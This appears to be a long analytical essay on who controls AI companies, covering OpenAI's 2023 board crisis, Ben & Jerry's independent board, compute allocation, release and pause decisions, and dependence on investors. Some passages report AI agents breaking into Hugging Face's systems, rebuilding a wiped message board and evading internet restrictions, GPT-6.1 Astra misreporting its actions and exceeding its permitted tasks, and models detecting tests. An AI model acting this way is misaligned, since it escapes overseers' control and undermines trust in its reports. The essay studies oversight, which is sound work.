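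The most serious allegation was about safety. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Murati answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Sutskever had passed a similar accusation about GPT-4 Turbo to OpenAI's board of directors. Under questioning, he admitted he had not asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

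When Musk's lawyer asked about the directors' accusations, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of it, according to Gold and Delouya (2026) in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*.

### The memo and the dismissal

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns. After further talks, the outside directors asked him for supporting screenshots. Sutskever thought the request had probably come from D'Angelo. He wrote a 52-page memo and, on its first page, accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

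Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the three outside directors, in a self-deleting email. He said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever thought the right response was to dismiss Altman.

On a video call at noon on 17 November, without Brockman present, the directors told Altman that he was losing his job and his board seat. Microsoft had a few minutes' warning. The public announcement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Fried and Reiter write that Brockman resigned in protest, though they also cite a report that the board had first removed him as a director.

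### Five days in November

Microsoft publicly affirmed its partnership with OpenAI while privately pressing for Altman's return. Thrive Capital and other investors campaigned for it too. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without him, and Kwon said the directors' duty could not be to let it die. Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever confirmed this exchange and remembered her putting it even more bluntly.

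The directors also discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever recalled a call that weekend with Dario and Daniela Amodei, but did not know which side had contacted the other first. He opposed the idea and remembered the other directors being more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that it stood by its decision to remove Altman. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join it to run a new AI research team. The next day, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever and Murati, signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned.

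By 22 November the board had given in. The table shows what each side wanted and what it got.

| Person or group | Wanted | Formal votes after the dismissal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and McCauley | Altman's removal | 2 of 4 | Altman returned and they left the board |
| D'Angelo | Altman's removal | 1 of 4 | Altman returned, but D'Angelo kept his seat |
| Sutskever | Altman's removal, then his return | 1 of 4 | Altman returned and Sutskever left the board |
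| Altman | To get his job back | None | Returned as chief executive, and as a director in March 2024 |
| Microsoft | Altman's return | None | Altman returned, and Microsoft gained the right to appoint a board observer |
| Staff who signed the letter | Altman's return and a new board | None | Altman returned, and all but one of the directors left |

After Sutskever changed his mind, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had three of the four votes and could lawfully have refused. They lost to people who had no votes but could leave the company or help others to leave.

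### Where the accounts conflict

Murati's wishes are the hardest to establish. She testified that Altman said opposite things to different people and was "creating chaos". But she wanted him to stay and pressed the board for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times. In texts that came out at the trial, Altman asked her whether things were going "directionally good or bad", and she answered "Sam this is very bad", Fortune (2026) reported.

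Field (2026) writes in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the documents "mostly confuse her own story". According to a summary of the article, Murati discussed Altman's possible return with him while privately supporting the board's decision, and the final number of signatures was above 750.

Murati may have had consistent reasons. She could have believed the complaints, thought the dismissal hasty, and then wanted Altman back to save the company. She told the court she had feared that researchers would defect to Google DeepMind or xAI. Rallying staff around Microsoft and Salesforce, OpenAI's largest partners, was central to her plan to hold the company together, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian report based on Forbes.

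The staff letter is just as hard to interpret. Fortune reported that Sutskever signed it to keep the company from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Time noted that employees also held valuable equity. The signatures of 91% of the staff are good evidence that almost everyone wanted OpenAI to survive, but weaker evidence that they wanted Altman in charge.

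Several witnesses had interests of their own. Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Murati now runs a competing AI company. Musk's side paid its governance expert, David Schizer, $1,500 an hour. Schizer testified that a nonprofit board should not tolerate a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and falsely says that none was required. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove those facts.

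On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of discussion, the nine jurors in Musk's case against OpenAI found that he had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune noted that the jurors did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint, and Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they did not reach the separate question of whether Microsoft had assisted in any wrongdoing. The testimony is sworn evidence, but no court has determined who was telling the truth.

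### The law firm's review

After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board set up a committee to investigate his dismissal. Its members were the two directors who had just joined, Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. They hired the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal, as Stokel-Walker notes.

OpenAI published a short summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its authority, but Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. The directors had acted in good faith and had not expected to destabilise the company, but they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry, advance notice to important partners or a chance for Altman to respond. OpenAI announced his return to the board at the same time.

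Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, which is a reason for some caution about their conclusion that the issue was trust. Sutskever said he knew of nothing that cast doubt on their independence, but he was too far removed to judge the investigation. Their conclusion fits the testimony of Toner and McCauley, which was mostly about honesty. But trust and safety overlap here, because one of the alleged lies was about whether a model needed a safety review, and directors responsible for safety can't do their job if the chief executive misleads people about that.

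### No real power, or power badly used

One explanation of these events is that the board never had real power because it needed executives for information, employees to do the work, and Microsoft for computing power and money. On this view, any attempt to dismiss Altman would have failed. Another is that the board had enough power but wasted it. The difference matters for board design because better directors would help only if the second explanation is at least partly right.

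Plenty of evidence points to poor preparation. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. His memo suggested people the board might want to talk to, but he didn't know whether anyone had followed up. It "didn't occur" to him to check Murati's claims with the people she named. He also expected employees not to feel strongly either way about the dismissal.

The directors then left others to explain what had happened. McCauley said the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". The board gave no examples, so staff had little to weigh against that version. Even Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, wanted a better explanation.

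But more preparation would have been risky, because each extra interview would have brought in another person who might tell Altman. Sutskever believed that Altman could stop the process if he found out. If Sutskever was right, the board could use its power only by surprise. A fuller explanation also would not have changed the employees' financial interests or Microsoft's need for a working partner.

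The board could and did remove Altman, but without help from employees and Microsoft it could not keep him out and also keep the company intact, so neither explanation is right as it stands. It could probably have kept him out if it had been willing to lose most of the staff. Toner seemed prepared to consider that, while Sutskever said destroying OpenAI was "definitely" not consistent with its mission at the time. Nobody knows whether careful preparation would have won over employees and Microsoft. But Sutskever and Murati had both criticised Altman before the dismissal and signed the letter three days after it, which suggests that the board had some support and lost it.

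### Ben & Jerry's

Another independent board, at Ben & Jerry's, had narrower powers and a much stronger opponent. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an 11-member board with nine independent directors who would choose their own successors. Unilever owned all the shares but could not remove those nine.

The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for protecting the brand. It could block the chief executive's licensing decisions if it reasonably judged them harmful to the brand's integrity. Unilever controlled the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom every employee ultimately reported.

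Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever kept their disputes private for two decades. Then in July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the contract of its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, because the directors objected to sales in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever opposed the decision. The Ben & Jerry's chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence to the announcement against the board's wishes, saying that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. A year later, Unilever gave Zinger the rights he needed to run the local business permanently.

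Fried and Reiter describe several other disputes, which give a longer record than OpenAI's.

| Dispute | What the independent directors wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont factory, 2008 | To keep it open | Unilever dropped the closure, by the board's account |
| Sales in the occupied territories, 2021–22 | To end them | Unilever transferred the business to Zinger, and sales continued |
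| Lawsuit over the transfer, 2022 | To challenge it | Unilever settled, promising $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups and purchases from Palestinian almond growers |
| Choice of those groups, 2023–24 | To fund the groups their chair picked | Unilever refused, and an arbitrator found its first refusal reasonable |
| Board seats, 2025–26 | To stay in office | The new parent company changed the bylaws, and all the independent directors left |

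The new parent was The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which Unilever created in 2025 to take over its ice cream brands. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified board chair Anuradha Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge both changes, so the last dispute may not be over.

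The independent directors had enough power to make Unilever negotiate and pay, but not enough to carry out a decision that depended on Unilever's employees and property. Unilever could use its rights as an owner against them. At OpenAI, Microsoft and the employees had no formal right to reinstate Altman, so they had to make it too damaging for the board to refuse.

### Do such boards harm their own cause?

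Fried and Reiter call what happened at both companies "double trouble", meaning that directors appointed to protect a mission hurt or endangered investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They think directors may take reckless risks when neither investors nor bonuses can discipline them. They doubt either crisis would have happened under directors accountable to people with money at stake.

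Fried and Reiter's strongest evidence that the directors defeated their own purpose comes from Ben & Jerry's. The directors wanted to stop the sales, and Zinger ended up with a permanent right to make them. At OpenAI, the directors tried to remove Altman, but he stayed and most of them left. Fried and Reiter add that the company may have become less safe, because safety-minded leaders such as Sutskever and Murati later left to found competitors. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he was judging the directors by the result, not calling them bad people or saying they did the wrong thing.

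The failed dismissal's effect on safety is less clear than its effect on Altman. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Murati had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. A fair test would also compare OpenAI after the dismissal failed with what would have happened if the board had never acted, which nobody can observe.

The harm to investors is also uncertain. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value soon after the 2021 announcement and, by Gioino's figures, between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever had also published disappointing results, and the news report that Fried and Reiter cite for the initial fall attributed it to rising commodity prices. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement after both the boycott and the failure of a much larger plan to buy a healthcare business.

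OpenAI's investors narrowly avoided disaster. The whole company was worth a little over $80 billion when the board dismissed Altman. At the 2026 trial, one of OpenAI's lawyers cited an estimate that the nonprofit's stake alone was worth $200 billion.

The events at OpenAI also fit the more common criticism that mission-driven boards do too little, since the directors gave way within days. Toner and McCauley argued similarly, in an article quoted by Time, that companies' efforts to regulate themselves would be unenforceable under "immense profit incentives", and that governments had to provide outside oversight.

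Fried and Reiter's remedy for investors is an override clause, which they call a kill switch. They credit Anthropic with adopting one that lets a supermajority of shareholders end its trust. But they wrote before the company listed on the stock market. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can now overrule the trust together, the clause may no longer give outside investors the protection that Fried and Reiter describe. They also concede that such a clause makes the trust more likely to do too little, and they don't claim to know whether society is better off with one.

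### Disputes that leave no record

Two companies are a small sample, and OpenAI's directors tried to dismiss Altman only once. A researcher could add other disputes at OpenAI, such as the resistance from attorneys general to its 2024 restructuring plan, or Musk's earlier bid for control. Altman testified that Musk initially wanted "total control" of any for-profit company but promised to give some of it up later. The other founders feared he would keep it, and Musk left the board in 2018.

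Even that dispute is hard to reconstruct. Altman suggested at the trial that Musk left because he had lost confidence in OpenAI, but OpenAI had attributed his departure on its website to a possible conflict of interest with his company Tesla. OpenAI's people and rules have also changed since then, so the outcome of a dispute in 2018 or 2023 is only indirect evidence of what its present board could do.

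Public disputes are also unusual. If both sides can tell who would win, the weaker side has good reason to give way quietly, so open fights tend to happen when one side has misjudged its strength. Sutskever misjudged how the staff would react, and the directors of Ben & Jerry's may have misjudged what Unilever could do without their consent. A researcher who studies only open fights will see more failed rebellions than successful warnings.

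Quiet disagreements can last a long time. Sutskever wanted Altman gone for at least a year but didn't formally propose removing him because he expected to lose. Anyone reading the board's votes from that period could have mistaken his silence for support. His view came out in detail only because lawyers in a lawsuit about something else questioned him under oath. The independent directors at Ben & Jerry's likewise considered suing Unilever years before the public break.

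Fried expects Anthropic's override to work in the same quiet way. He told Gioino that the trustees will probably back off if investors strongly dislike what they are planning. A search for contested decisions would then find nothing.

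## Who can start or stop training and release

Open fights over a chief executive are rare, but AI companies constantly decide which projects get computing power, when to train a model and whether to release it. These decisions shape the technology more directly than most board votes. For each one, a researcher can ask who proposes it, whom they must consult, who has the authority to stop it, who has the technical means to do so, and what the board hears while it can still change the result.

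A new model begins with pretraining, in which thousands of chips run for weeks or months while the model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to carry out tasks, test it, and often use it inside the company before any customer sees it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, can make the release inevitable.

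### Computing power

Computing power is scarce, so its allocation shows what a company's leaders prioritize. Someone senior chooses among teams' requests for chips, but outsiders seldom learn who. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, assigns a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" to the policy, but doesn't specify an amount.

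In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever, the chief scientist and at first also a board member, led the team with another OpenAI researcher, Jan Leike. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that the team had at times been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI disbanded it. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people who knew the team's work, that the team never came close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips. If so, the public promise and Sutskever's positions were not enough to secure the team's computing budget.

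The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total then grew tenfold, the promised 20% would be 2% of the new total.

Anthropic has disclosed that safety work received roughly 6% of its research computing power during one sample week of July 2026, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. This can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20%, which was a share of all the computing power the company had secured, including what it needed to serve customers. A single week also reveals little about who wins when teams compete for chips. Monthly figures would show whether safety work gets a smaller share before a big launch, and a list of refused requests for chips would show who turned them down.

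### One model on its way to release

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is unusually well documented in public. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, Deepa Seetharaman of Reuters reported that the model needed extra layers of protection during development as well as at release.

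Two days later OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had strengthened its protections against misuse. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that only businesses got access at first, so that they could fix their own weaknesses. The release came 27 days after the first public warning.

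OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains its rules for dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or someone he designates, but it has no veto. The board can reverse the decision. To find out who controlled Astra's release, a researcher would need the group's recommendation, the name of the person who approved the release, and the date when the board's safety committee first saw the evidence.

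The same version required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August OpenAI paused only the activities that fell short of its new requirements. Whether it followed the rule depends on when it specified those safeguards and controls, and on whether the rule was still in force.

### Who can carry out a stop

An order to stop is useful only if somebody can carry it out and the person giving it knows there is a problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the ability to carry out the order "technical control", and use "institutional control" to mean that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that a stop is necessary.

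The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in summer 2026 exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's ability to recognize a problem and to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. For about two months, executives and directors had the authority to intervene but no clear reason to. OpenAI also wiped a message board that the agents had set up to communicate, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

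OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks, Seetharaman reported. So someone at OpenAI could stop much of its research at short notice, at least after a public embarrassment. In September the company also had training of its most advanced models on hold after an agent got around internet restrictions to use a public chatbot, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

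The people with the technical means to stop a model are usually engineers and security staff, and their permissions deserve as much attention as the organization chart. In security plans from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring more than one person to authorize access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. This rule makes it harder for any one person, however senior, to secretly copy or release a model, but it does not determine who can stop a training run.

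Anthropic's current policy recommends that, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, companies adopt controls that restrict even their chief executive's ability to get around internal rules on AI use. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other companies don't.

A government can also stop a company from offering a model, even if its chief executive objects. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut down two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #173* that officials had called Dario Amodei, who tried to explain why he saw no need to withdraw the model.

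### Anthropic's written procedure

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is clearer than its share prospectus about who has the final say on a dangerous model. Version 3.4, in force from July 2026, requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify those dangers.

| Step | Who has the authority under version 3.4 |
|---|---|
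| Assess the risks and draft the report | Anthropic's own experts |
| Comment on the draft | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders |
| Approve the report and any plans to develop or deploy models | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Receive the decision and the report afterwards | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Change the policy | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer, after consulting the trust |

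The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the case for going ahead. Marginal risk is the danger a company's models add to what rivals' models already create. A developer might argue, for example, that withholding a model would make little difference because a competitor sells something just as dangerous. In such cases the trust has a veto, which it lacks over most of the company's business.

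But executives have a large say in whether that veto applies. They approve the report that makes the argument, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. The officer also works at a company the chief executive runs, which makes it harder to refuse alone.

The timing of risk analyses also limits the board. Anthropic does not issue a Risk Report with every release. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but it has 30 days to do so after recognizing that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. Staff could therefore use such a model for weeks before the analysis appears. Directors and trustees may hear about the risks sooner, since Anthropic must regularly brief the trust on training and test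 results, and at least 200 employees see the full reports. The trust can also demand an outside review.

Anthropic's release schedule also leaves directors less time to investigate. Wang and Soni report that the company's prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier. Even the executives may know less than they need to. Anthropic warned investors that models can recognize when they are being tested, and that some abilities may be discovered only after release.

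### What twelve companies promised

Most leading AI developers have published a safety framework of this kind. In December 2025 the research organization SaferAI assessed twelve of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyze, and reduce risks, and how they divide responsibility for them.

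For each company, the evaluators scored every criterion, quoted the relevant text and explained their reasoning, making 780 judgments in all. They weighted the criteria and combined the scores into a percentage. A high score means a company has put many recognized practices in writing. It does not show that the company follows them or that they work well. The evaluators acknowledge that the scoring was partly subjective.

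Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. An imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| | Median company | Best existing practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 18% | 54% |
| Dividing responsibility and oversight | 20% | 75% |

The gap was widest for responsibility and oversight, which includes the board's role. This is apparently the area where companies could improve most by adopting one another's rules, which would require no new science.

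Executive accountability was weakest where the frameworks left room for discretion. Most of them used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who made the final decision or who could veto it. A chief executive could therefore comply with such a framework whether or not they paused development.

The frameworks also gave boards few independent sources of information. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% and was the only company to describe such a role in detail, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% each. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors, who check whether staff follow the rules. Without a risk officer or auditors, directors rely more on reports from the executives who want to release the model.

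### What Anthropic has changed since

Anthropic's score is out of date because the company rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. The version in force when the evaluation came out, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, from 2023, had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

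The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic still promises to delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But that promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

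In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it may choose to pause even when the policy does not require it. Anyone running a company can already do that. A binding rule matters because a worried employee or trustee can invoke it against an executive who wants to continue. Replacing part of that rule with judgment gave more control to the people who make the judgment, usually the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

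The trust gained some authority over the same period. According to Anthropic, a second April revision let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. This gives the trust better information, but a critical review does not by itself stop a model from being trained or released.

Stelling and colleagues had warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. Anthropic's requirement for board and trust approval partly addresses this by making more people responsible for that argument. Critics were not satisfied, and Nathan Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on using models internally, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework,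 which gives companies a reason to promise less.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behavior than in the previous model. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these two areas.

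Jain is on record giving the reasons for the cancellation, but neither Rai nor NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says who made the decision. They don't say whether Jain's team recommended it, Altman approved it, or the board's safety committee took part. They also give no numerical threshold that would let an outsider check how far the model fell short.

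OpenAI had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and it announced the cancellation on the eve of its developer conference. Because the decision visibly disrupted the company's plans, it is less likely to have been purely for show. It still isn't evidence that safety staff overruled anybody, because no account identifies an executive who wanted to go ahead.

Outside pressure may also have influenced the decision. Altman had joined calls for slower AI development earlier that month, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. OpenAI stopped the release but kept the underlying model for further training, according to Asianet Newsable.

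### Anthropic delays its next training run

Anthropic acted at an earlier stage, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted the time to improve its alignment work and its protection of model weights. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He also said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable.

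Amodei is on record announcing and defending the delay, so he is the obvious person to question about it. The announcement does not establish whether he made the decision alone, whether the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed it, or whether the board and the trust had any say. The policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it likes, so the decision did not have to be based on a rule.

The skeptical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are ready. The 14-day wait has a similar weakness, because it exempts safety research and the company decides what qualifies.

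Some evidence suggests that the delay was real. Anthropic's registration statement of 26 October had already disclosed a decision to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches thinks this is the same delay and accepts that the schedule changed in some way, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic might be able to confirm the dates.

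The delay postponed a future model while Anthropic kept releasing current products. It had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But Amodei also cites an earlier sacrifice. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, and he thinks it lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to recognize that point and act on it. The promise depends on the judgment of the person it is supposed to restrain, which is a reason for someone else to have the authority to stop training.

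### A test for claims about control

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a way to tell a real answer from a reassuring one. Anyone who claims that a company can stop a dangerous system should be able to give four things:

1. The name of the person who owns the decision. A committee or job title is not enough.
2. The date when the arrangement took effect or will do so.
3. A number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge.
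4. A stop that somebody has used or has tested under independent observation, or an honest admission that neither has happened.

The three cases above all fall short.

| Case | Person | Date | Number | Stop used or tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's approval procedure | Job titles only | 8 July 2026 | A report every three to six months, but no count of challenges | No example in the policy |
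| GPT-6.1 Astra | Jain gave reasons, decider not named | Announced 28 September 2026 | None | Release stopped |
| Anthropic's training delay | Amodei announced it, decider not named | November 2026 to January 2027 | At least six weeks | Start delayed, by the company's account |

The missing names are the easiest gap to fix. Outsiders can look up who Anthropic's chief executive is, but they can't tell from the title who was consulted, who objected, or whether the chief executive simply accepted a recommendation. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record this before acting, so that nobody can add a convenient objection afterwards. The public version of the record would not name junior staff who objected.

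They also want companies to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Neither number measures safety, since the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. But if checking keeps falling behind, the company is starting new models before anyone has dealt with the problems in the last one. A board could use these figures to see that its right to intervene was becoming useless.

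The main objection to the test is Bachrach and Baratz's problem of anticipated reactions. Suppose Anthropic's researchers know that the Responsible Scaling Officer will reject any model without a certain safeguard, so they always build the safeguard first. There are then no stops to count, although the veto has affected every proposal.

Rosenbacke and colleagues partly allow for this by warning against treating the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops may mean vigilant supervision or careless work earlier on. They think counting the decisions that changed after a challenge is more revealing. Even that count would miss the safeguard in the example, because nobody needed to challenge the researchers. A practice drill would help show that a stop works technically, but not that an executive would order one if it meant losing a major launch.

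An unused veto also works only while people believe someone might use it. Bank supervisors rely mostly on questions and warnings, which banks take seriously because harsher measures can follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss regulator FINMA, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. To find out whether an unused veto matters at an AI company, a researcher could compare early plans for a model with the version staff submitted for approval, then ask the staff what they changed and whose refusal they expected.

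## Dependence on owners, investors, computing suppliers and staff

A company can have full authority to train and release its models and still depend on others for chips, money and labor. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that outsiders gain power over an organization by controlling something it needs and cannot easily replace. This idea, called resource dependence theory, helps explain how Microsoft, which had no vote on OpenAI's board, could help overturn one of the board's decisions in 2023.

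According to Pfeffer and Salancik, a company depends more on a supplier when the resource is more important, the supplier has more freedom to decide who gets it, and there are fewer other sources. A resource can be important even if it costs little, as electricity is to an office that would stop work without it.

Suppliers need their customers too. The sociologist Richard Emerson proposed in 1962 that one side's power over another equals the other side's dependence on it, so a researcher has to measure dependence in both directions. For an AI company, that means five steps:

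1. List the resources the company could not operate without, such as chips, cash, skilled staff and sales channels.
2. Find each supplier's share of each resource.
3. Estimate the time and cost of switching, including penalties and the work of adapting software to different chips.
4. Read the contracts for exclusivity, minimum payments, exit rights, conditions attached to money, and rights to information or consultation.
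5. Work out what the supplier would lose by withdrawing. If it would lose more than it could hope to gain, the threat is not credible.

The supplier must also want something. Amazon may have great leverage over Anthropic and no opinion about who sits on its board.

### Microsoft's looser hold on OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI depended on Microsoft for most of its money and computing power. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) reports that Altman told an interviewer OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. The two companies have since renegotiated twice (Microsoft 2025; Microsoft 2026).

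| | After October 2025 | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive until artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Where OpenAI may sell | Access for software developers only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, until AGI | Any cloud, but products normally appear first on Azure |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Until independent experts confirmed AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

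The old terms gave both companies a stake in how AGI was defined. OpenAI describes AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and leaked documents also tied it to $100 billion in profits. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) argues that such a threshold can reward delay and vagueness about what a model can do. The payments no longer depend on that threshold.

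Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from about 27% in October 2025 to 24% in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Amazon is another large supplier to OpenAI. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and that OpenAI was to add $100 billion to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business. But OpenAI had promised to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure services, so Microsoft remains very hard to replace.

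Microsoft would lose a lot of business if it broke with OpenAI completely. It received $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter ending in September 2026, almost 11% of its sales. Earlier that year, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion commercial contract backlog (The Decoder, *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*). But Microsoft's license would let it keep using OpenAI's technology until 2032, which makes a dispute less damaging.

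Microsoft could more plausibly threaten to delay additional chips. In early 2026 it was already giving scarce chips to its own products first, then to its researchers, and then to Azure's customers. An outsider would struggle to tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary shortage.

### Who supplies Anthropic

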